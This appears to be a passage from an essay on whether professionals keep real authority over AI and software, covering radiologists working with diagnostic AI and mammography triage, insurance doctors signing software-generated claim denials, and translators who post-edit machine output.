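In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The study first circulated as a working paper in 2023. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and at other times also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI saw only the image. To judge accuracy, the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists who had seen the X-ray and the history, which gave them something closer to a right answer to compare with.

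The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Showing radiologists its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

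Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds of disease. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. A *b* above 1 means the person gives the AI too much weight, which is automation bias, and a *b* below 1 means the person gives it too little, which the paper calls automation neglect. The radiologists' estimated *d* was close to 1 and their estimated *b* was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight.

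Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists also made a second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 8, making them 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If her *b* is 0.5, she moves only to about 41 per cent, which would be too cautious if the prediction were independent. But if the AI is reacting largely to the same shadow, its prediction adds little new information and should perhaps only double the odds, to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. In that case she has moved too far. This mistake explains how extra information could make a judgement worse.

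They therefore recommend that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI without a radiologist, and few to a radiologist who has seen its prediction. This is a serious argument against the usual assumption that an expert with a machine must be better than either alone. It is also evidence against the idea that radiologists' authority is ceremonial, because the radiologists kept the power to decide and used it, often to depart from a prediction that was better than their own.

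Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for hospitals today. The AI dated from 2019, the analysis focused on two broad types of abnormality, and nobody's health depended on the answers. But the radiologists performed about as well as those who had originally diagnosed the patients, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Radiologists may give AI too little weight, but a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that many still accept its errors. In Sánchez's account, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

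| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The study shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

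Readers can also be misled when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez also reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. This study was also small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

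These results are more consistent than they first appear, because radiologists in all of these experiments let the AI influence them but were poor at judging when it should. The chest radiologists at Urbanside seem to have done better, perhaps because they formed an opinion first and then had time to examine each mark. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that AI will make some mistakes humans would not, even where it is more reliable on average, so radiologists must evaluate each of its decisions. The experiments suggest that this is difficult to do.

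### A trial in which AI chose the number of readers

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women have no cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided whether a second radiologist was needed by giving each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and for examinations that scored 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. The radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

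The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports those diagnosed afterwards.

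| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

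Each mammogram in the AI group received about 1.15 readings on average, compared with 2.07 in the other group, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. The fourth row matters most for safety, because a cancer that appears between two screenings may be one that the readers missed. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The result therefore rules out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but does not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

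Finding some of the extra cancers may not have benefited the women. Screening found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue in the AI group and 45 in the other group, and some of these might never have caused illness. About half of the extra cancers of this type were high-grade, which is more worrying. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

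MASAI is the clearest case in radiology of a decision passing from people to software. Ordinary double reading gives every woman a second opinion, but in the trial the risk score determined who got one, and most women did not. The remaining reader's role was far from ceremonial, because a radiologist still had to judge every case before a woman could be called back or cleared. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, said the results potentially justified using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists so that they could focus on other clinical tasks.

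Somebody also has to choose the score at which a second radiologist becomes necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study published in March 2026, shows why that score may need to change over time. It tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, where the system found more cancers than the first human reader. Simulations suggested that it could replace the second reader, cutting reading time by 32 per cent and raising detection by 17.7 per cent. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. By Freidson's reasoning, radiologists as a profession would keep some authority if they set and checked such thresholds themselves.

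### Reports that arrive already written

At Urbanside, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's. Software that drafts the report can reverse this order, so the radiologist starts with the AI's answer and looks for reasons to change it.

Some drafting tools raise this problem more than others. Rad AI, which the former radiologist Jeff Chang co-founded, makes tools that generate the conclusions section of a report, which he says saves radiologists close to an hour per shift. Aidoc's First Read goes further, because it analyses the chest X-ray itself and drafts preliminary findings. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports the company's June 2026 announcement that the FDA had granted the product a "breakthrough" designation. This status is meant to speed up the review of promising devices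 but does not permit their sale.

The case for First Read comes from its maker, Aidoc, which says the product is designed to reduce the time radiologists spend on reporting and interpretation, leaving them more for "higher-value clinical judgment". Aidoc also says its wider platform supports care in nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed over 120 million patient cases. Those figures indicate the company's reach, but a hospital cannot use them to work out how often First Read's drafts are wrong or how many of the errors a busy radiologist would notice. Saving time on interpretation to make room for judgement also seems odd, since interpreting the image is the judgement for which hospitals employ radiologists.

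Better evidence on diagnostic AI may come from a consortium that twelve American health systems formed with Aidoc in August 2026. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) lists such evidence among the things the health systems intend to contribute. Studies that did not involve Aidoc, the supplier, would be more convincing. New "AI-native" radiology practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and in some cases to improve diagnosis, according to Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

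### Proposals to do without the radiologist

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the United States, said that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they dealt with the regulations. He proposed that AI read images first, starting with breast screening, and that radiologists check only those it found abnormal. He asked other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who leads a small hospital with tight finances, said the change would be a "game-changer".

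Katz's plan goes further than MASAI, where a radiologist read every mammogram. If the AI considered a woman's mammogram normal, she would get her result without any radiologist having seen it. The radiologist would have neither authority over the decision nor even a ceremonial role in it.

Some evidence supports the idea. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 on a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, in which AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists, identifying 246 cancers to their 250. But radiologists still discussed the flagged examinations at a consensus conference before calling anyone back. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations that comes closer to what Katz has in mind. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated high-risk, they would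 have had about 70 per cent less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening.

David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same audience that a negative result from its AI was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. That error rate is low partly because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. Double reading in MASAI found it in about 50 of every 10,000. At that rate, a machine that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about 50 times in 10,000, and one that was wrong 3 times would miss roughly one cancer in 17. Human readers miss cancers too, so the AI's figure may still be good, but it needs to be compared with theirs over the same period and in similar women.

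Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish and Norwegian results, at least for mammograms. But Katz's claim about replacing a great deal of radiologists also goes further than the evidence supports, since most of it concerns screening for a single disease. A radiologist reading a chest scan may have to recognise many conditions, including ones nobody asked about. Both men have a stake in the argument, since hospitals want to save money on radiologists and radiologists want to keep their work. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives another reason for caution. AI generally detected more cancers than radiologists in specially arranged reading tests, but did about as well as radiologists when researchers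 compared it with the original readings from routine screening.

### Where authority has moved

Radiology fits the description of a ceremonial profession badly at present, although some of its tasks are closer to it than others.

| Task | Who settles it | What would show a further shift |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the queue | Software, where hospitals use it for triage | Scans at the back of the queue go unread |
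| Number of readers for a mammogram | The AI's risk score, in MASAI | Low scores lead to no human reading |
| Whether a marked area matters | The radiologist | Radiologists accept nearly all marks, including wrong ones |
| Content of the report | The radiologist, who may start from a draft | Radiologists sign drafts that contain errors they could have seen |
| Final reading | The radiologist | Regulators approve AI-only readings and insurers pay for them |

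A change in the last row would be public because it would take new regulations or payment rules. The row above it is harder to observe and could change first. A radiologist who studies an X-ray and agrees with the draft produces the same signed report as one who barely looks at the X-ray. Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate how often clinicians disagree with AI and test how well they perform without it. The rate of disagreement would mean little by itself, like the footbridge engineer's override rate. A hospital could learn more by giving radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, putting errors into some of the drafts, and counting how many of those errors they corrected under their usual time pressure.

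## Insurance company doctors who sign decisions made by software

In many American states, a health insurer must have one of its own doctors review a claim before refusing it for medical reasons, a rule that resembles Medicare's rule for scans. By law, these doctors, known as medical directors, have the authority that the German loan consultants lost. The dispute is about whether they use it or merely sign refusals produced by software.

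### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Usually a doctor or hospital treats the patient and then sends the insurer a claim for payment. For some treatments, the doctor must first ask whether the insurer will pay, a step called prior authorization. Either way, the insurer can refuse to pay on the grounds that the treatment is not "medically necessary".

According to ProPublica's 2023 investigation of the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum, a nurse usually screens a claim and a medical director reviews it. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the insurer's coverage policy and apply medical expertise. If the insurer refuses the claim, the patient can appeal to the insurer and, under some plans, to an independent reviewer. Software can generally approve claims by itself, because the requirement for a doctor's review is meant to protect patients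 from unfair refusals.

Refusing a claim in this way can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. It therefore often made sense to pay for cheap tests without checking whether patients had needed them.

### Cigna's list

More than a decade ago, Cigna found a way to refuse such claims cheaply. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, listed the tests and procedures that the company would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and sent the mismatches to a medical director to refuse. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica describes it as a matching rule, not a system that learned from data, so the case is evidence more about automation in general than about AI.

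Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna's letter called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency, though it would have been hard to diagnose without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that he had needed it, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to his records,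 so somebody had presumably looked at them, which is necessary for a real review but doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anybody care. That is a fair distinction, although the patient is still billed. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that the purpose was to approve claims, since Cigna had already been paying them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million,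 or roughly $135 per refusal.

Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for care that might harm the patient. But a rule written in advance covers typical patients, and Maryland, where van Terheyden lives, requires an insurer's doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would struggle to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked basic facts about the patient, so they could not have judged the claims properly without looking further.

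Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had not given their claims the thorough and fair review that state regulations require. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist.

### How much time a doctor has for each case

An inspector can test the claim that doctors review every refusal with simple arithmetic:

minutes available per case = (number of reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing per day) ÷ cases per day

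The medical director who signed van Terheyden's first refusal turned down 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or roughly 3,025 a day over about 40 working days. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the refusals would have taken her about an hour a day.

How long a proper review takes depends on the case, so the table tries several assumptions.

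| Assumed time per review | Reviews one doctor can do in eight hours | Doctors needed for 3,025 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 6 to 7 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 32 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 63 |

Even at one minute per claim, her workload would have required more than six people. The exact length of a proper review therefore doesn't affect the conclusion that she could not have examined most of these claims.

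Too little time on a case proves that the doctor did not examine it, but a doctor who takes longer may still sign without looking. Averages can also mislead, because a doctor who passed 99 obvious cases at one second each and studied the hundredth for ten minutes would average about seven seconds, and might have done the job well. An inspector needs the time spent on each case, and ideally a record of which documents the doctor opened.

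### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery

Doctors and nurses can have enough time for a case and still have little freedom to disagree with the software. That was the complaint about nH Predict, a model that forecasts how long a patient will need to recover in a nursing home. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed the model, and insurers used it for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government-run Medicare.

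Ross and Herman, reporters for the medical news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter, for whom the model had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a smaller company called Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care. Two days before the insurer stopped paying, a NaviHealth medical director cited the forecast in asserting that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. The records show that the doctor used the forecast, but not whether the doctor would have reached a different conclusion without it.

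STAT's later reporting gives stronger evidence of pressure. *Denied by AI*, a summary of STAT's 2023 series, reports that NaviHealth set an overall target to keep stays within 1 per cent of the days the model projected, and that employees who strayed from its forecasts risked dismissal. The target had been 3 per cent in 2022, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

This target is tight. If a case manager has 100 patients, each forecast to stay 16.6 days, the forecasts total 1,660 days and a margin of 1 per cent allows about 17 extra days across all the patients. If one patient stayed 17 days longer, the rest would have to leave on schedule unless others recovered early. Applied to each patient separately, the margin would be about four hours. However, the target applied to case managers, so it is less direct evidence about the doctors who signed the refusals.

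UnitedHealth and NaviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. A NaviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the company did not use it to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive the same, adding that it decides coverage by Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But if employees can lose their jobs for departing from the algorithm's forecast, the forecast works much like a decision, even if the companies are right that no rule told doctors to follow it. It can still be a useful guide for planning a patient's discharge.

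The estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealth said the suit had no merit. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that by late September 2026 the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Surviving that challenge does not mean the plaintiffs have proved their allegations.

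The suit alleges that over 90 per cent of refusals based on nH Predict are overturned when patients appeal. This figure covers only appealed refusals, and few patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so social media posts in September 2026 were wrong to present the figure as the model's error rate. Appeals also usually succeed across Medicare Advantage. In 2023, patients appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals and won nearly 82 per cent of those appeals, according to Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence*. Appeals therefore overturned about one refusal in ten, and nobody can tell from these figures how many of the rest were wrong.

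### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may do so. They must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Signing a decision without reading these records would not satisfy the law.

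The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which is broad enough to include a matching rule like PxDx. It covers reviews both before and after treatment. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. A letter refusing a doctor's request must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The treating doctor can then question that person, who could also end up being blamed for the software's mistake.

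The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). Doctors had an interest in the outcome because the requests that insurers refuse are theirs. The committee itself was concerned that AI could reinforce human bias while appearing neutral.

State officials check compliance during periodic visits to each health plan and can inspect the software. They can fine a plan for each failure, and a wilful violation is a crime. The law sets a maximum time for a decision, such as five business days for an ordinary request, but it sets no minimum time for a review and does not require plans to record when a doctor opened a file. An inspector who looked only at the software and the signed letters could therefore miss a process like Cigna's.

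*Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance's guidance for insurers, repeats the law's requirement that a licensed professional make the decision but leaves out the words about reviewing and considering. The law still binds insurers, but one that relied on the guidance might think a doctor's signature was enough.

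### The federal trial of AI-assisted approval

Original Medicare, the version the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, announced a six-year trial of prior authorization called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and initially covered 13 services, including electrical nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency chose these services because they have a history of fraud and overuse and can harm patients who don't need them.

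A doctor sends the request and supporting records to the private technology company that handles requests from the state. The company uses AI and its own clinicians to compare them with Medicare's existing criteria. CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

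Like the California law, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires an examination: the clinician must "conduct a medical review of the request and confirm" that it fails the criteria. But a clinician who confirms a refusal starts from an existing answer, as a radiologist does with a drafted report. CMS's answers to frequently asked questions describe a different order, in which a clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse. An inspector could find out which account is accurate by checking whether the software produced its answer before the clinician opened the file.

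WISeR also gave a more obviously ceremonial role to the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims. They still formally approve or deny claims, but for these services they must follow the technology company's decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies, and that the government should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect.

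Medicare pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but the technology companies receive a share of the money saved when a request does not lead to payment. This gives the companies a reason to refuse requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS counters this by auditing the companies' decisions, cutting their pay for inaccuracy, and withholding or taking back a payment if an appeal succeeds. However, low quality scores reduce pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the trial's records.

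According to the records, two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Healthcare Dive reported that Medicare Advantage plans, by comparison, approve 92 per cent of requests at least in part. CMS chose services for WISeR that it thought doctors overused, so more refusals are to be expected and do not prove that the reviews were careless. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

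*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals and told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company, Zyter, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of the trial. However, the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the trial.

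The arithmetic that is strong evidence against Cigna is inconclusive for these two companies. Their 20,000 refusals over about 60 working days come to 333 a day. Seven full-time clinicians could have reviewed them all at ten minutes each. If the companies had only two full-time clinicians between them, each case would have got less than three minutes. CMS would need the companies' staffing records to know which is closer to the truth.

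CMS's audits check whether decisions match Medicare's criteria, so software that was usually right could pass them even if the clinicians never read a file. To find out what the clinicians contribute, CMS could compare the software's answer with the final decision in each case, and ask independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals. The sample should include refusals that nobody appealed, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

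## Translators who correct machine output

Many translators now do part of their work by *post-editing*, or correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from the original text. They have more power over the result than the German loan consultants had, because they can usually change what the software wrote. But their pay has suffered while radiologists' has risen, and some say post-editing leaves out the part of the job they loved.

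### How post-editing works

Freelance translators get much of their work through agencies. When they work from the original, they write the whole translation themselves. In post-editing, the agency first runs the text through a machine translation or AI system, then pays the translator to check and correct the result. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, reports that many agencies stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch once these tools arrived.

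The translator typically sees the original on one side of the screen and the draft on the other, divided into segments of about a sentence. Long before generative AI, translation software filled in some segments from a *translation memory*, a store of sentences that people had translated earlier. One American translator quoted in *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies* (Jiménez-Crespo, 2025) expected to receive files in which AI had filled in the segments and the agency had locked some of them against changes.

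Suppose a translator is subtitling an English television drama in Czech. English has one word for "you", but Czech speakers choose between a formal and a familiar form, and two characters who fall in love will at some point switch to the familiar one. A translator who starts from the English script decides when that happens. A post-editor receives a machine draft that already has a form in every line. She can still move the switch to a later scene, but she has to notice that there was a choice and then change all the lines in between.

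| | Translating from the original | Post-editing for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| First version | The translator writes it | The agency's software writes it |
| What the translator reads | The original | The original and the draft, side by side |
| Wording and style | The translator chooses | The translator can change unlocked segments, if there is time |
| Rejecting the draft | There is no draft | Possible, but the translator may then be translating at the lower rate |
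| Refusing the job | Possible | Possible, at the risk of getting less work |

The rate agencies pay determines how much time translators can spend on a job. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

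A subtitler paid $1.50 per minute of video for post-editing, instead of $5 for translating, has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. If he used to translate ten minutes of video in an hour, he earned $50. To earn that by post-editing, he would have to finish about 33 minutes of video in an hour, which gives him 1.8 minutes for each minute of video. Watching that minute once leaves him 48 seconds to compare the draft with the dialogue and correct the errors.

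Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, said that checking a machine's translation thoroughly was two or three times harder than translating. This is one man's estimate, and newer systems may need less correction. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) reports that about half of the interviewees with post-editing experience found generative AI's drafts easier to revise than those of older systems. Even so, a pay rate that assumes quick corrections discourages translators from rewriting a sentence that is correct but dull.

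Some translators run the AI themselves. They choose the system, tell it who the readers are and what style to use, and ask for another version if they dislike the first. Mao and Zheng found that this gave them more autonomy than traditional post-editing. These translators still correct a machine's draft, but they also decide whether to generate one.

### What translators report about their work

The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional association, invited all 2,762 members to answer a questionnaire in August and September 2024. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025*, analysed 381 responses, excluding the few from translators who worked only in-house. Post-editing made up 23.5 per cent of respondents' translation work on average. A third did none, and 18 per cent said it made up more than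 half of their work.

Respondents rated their working lives from 1 to 5, with 3 as the neutral point. Their overall quality of working life averaged 3.58, slightly above the 3.43 British academics scored in a 2019 study. Control at work was the only one of its six parts on which they scored lower than the academics (2.91 against 3.45). They rated the fairness of their pay 2.64 and their enjoyment of post-editing 2.36.

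Respondents who did more post-editing felt that the job used their skills less, and this was the strongest of the negative correlations. They also reported less control, worse relations with the agencies and clients who gave them work, and less fair pay, but they thought better of translation technology. Each correlation relates only two measures, so other factors may partly explain it. Translators with more clients of their own felt that they had more control and fairer pay, and they were less willing to post-edit. Heavy post-editing may therefore partly reflect dependence on agencies, and translators who are short of work may accept more of it.

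Experience mattered, as it did among the loan consultants. Translators' willingness to post-edit began to decline at around ten years in the profession. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that post-editing became common from about 2016, so those who joined later had encountered it from the start. But even Affiliates, the most willing of the ITI's membership grades, averaged exactly 3, which is neutral. The bank's newcomers had gained a respected title they could not otherwise have had, whereas new translators who post-edit have usually trained to do the translating themselves.

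Two-thirds of the British respondents planned to stay in the profession for at least five more years. Those who enjoyed their work in general were more likely to plan to stay, but enjoying post-editing made no significant difference. Of the 212 people who answered an open question about what affected their working lives, 30 said they were considering another career, most often because of low rates or too little work. Translators who had already left the profession were unlikely to be ITI members, so the survey probably understates the discontent.

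More recently, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of the province's professional order of translators in November and December 2025. Of the order's roughly 2,750 members, 175 completed the questionnaire and others answered parts of it. When asked whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 per cent of 197 respondents said yes, 52.8 per cent said no, and 17.8 per cent were undecided. Bowker and Rodrigues call this somewhat starker than the British result, but the British question was about staying for five years and did not mention AI, so the two figures don't show that Quebec's translators are unhappier.

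Survey respondents in Quebec generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation towards post-editing. The most common answer about AI, given by 44 per cent, was mixed feelings, and more respondents felt positive than negative. Nearly half of those who described their background had worked for 21 years or more, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners. Of 48 translators in a position to supervise a student placement, 23 were less willing to do so than before or no longer willing. A degree must include a placement to count towards the title of certified translator in Quebec, so a shortage of supervisors could block the usual route into the profession.

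### Whether relying on AI for harder tasks does more damage

Mao and Zheng asked whether the type of task matters. In March and April 2025 they interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese and two British. They then analysed survey responses from 268 translators who used generative AI, most of whom worked between English and Chinese.

Of the interviewees, 63.4 per cent said AI had barely affected their professional identity, 24.3 per cent felt that this identity had eroded, and 12.2 per cent wanted to redefine the profession around skill with AI. Asked to describe their role since they began using AI, some called themselves "word surgeons" or "gatekeepers", and others "word babysitters" or "scapegoats". Beginners were more likely to choose unflattering terms. One video game translator came up with something creative, and others credited it to AI.

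The survey measured harm to professional identity by job dissatisfaction, lack of recognition and loss of status. Mao and Zheng conclude that relying on AI for complex tasks, such as creative or evaluative work, harms identity most, whereas using it for routine tasks, such as looking up terms, does not. The statistical evidence for this is weak because the link they found is indirect. Translators who used AI for complex tasks tended to credit it with contributing more of value. Those who credited it with more tended to see it as a collaborator rather than an assistant, and those who saw it as a collaborator tended to be less satisfied. Mao and Zheng did not find a simple association between using AI for complex tasks and lower satisfaction.

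The last link in the chain, between seeing AI as a collaborator and being dissatisfied, is statistically significant only by the lenient threshold Mao and Zheng used, which requires that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than one time in 10. Researchers usually require less than one time in 20. The links are also weak. The path from complex tasks to seeing AI as a collaborator has a coefficient of 0.08, and the path from there to dissatisfaction has one of 0.15. Their product is 0.012, so a large difference in reliance on AI would go with a barely perceptible difference in dissatisfaction by this route. The whole model accounts for 8.5 per cent of the variation in dissatisfaction and 1.6 per cent of the variation in loss of status.

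There is firmer evidence that translators who understood AI better were less dissatisfied with what it had done to their work. Understanding AI may reduce dissatisfaction, or people who dislike AI may avoid learning about it. The analysis also left out 84 respondents who did not use generative AI, some of whom may have refused it because they felt it threatened their profession.

Some translators have found ways to put their own judgement back into post-editing. Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026), in *You Sneak the Human Back in*, interviewed 110 professionally trained translators across Europe. They report that automatic translation turns creativity into a means to speed and efficiency, but that translators resist this in four ways:

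- They work closely with clients to fit a translation to its purpose and culture.
- They use the machine as a partner in writing, while keeping the interpretation in their own hands.
- They treat post-editing, which others dismiss as "scum work", as a chance to reinterpret the text.
- They develop creative and ethical strategies together with other translators.

Giustini and colleagues conclude that the technology can expand translators' creative autonomy, but their interviews don't show how many translators achieve this. Creative rewriting also takes a post-editor more time, and if she is on a fixed rate per word, the agency pays her the same for a sentence she rewrites as for one she leaves alone.

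### Jobs and pay

Machine translation began to affect employment well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. An analysis using variation in app use that should not itself affect translators' jobs supported this result, as did placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Frey estimates that about 28,000 jobs were lost between 2010 and 2023, most of them jobs that were never created. According to VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general.

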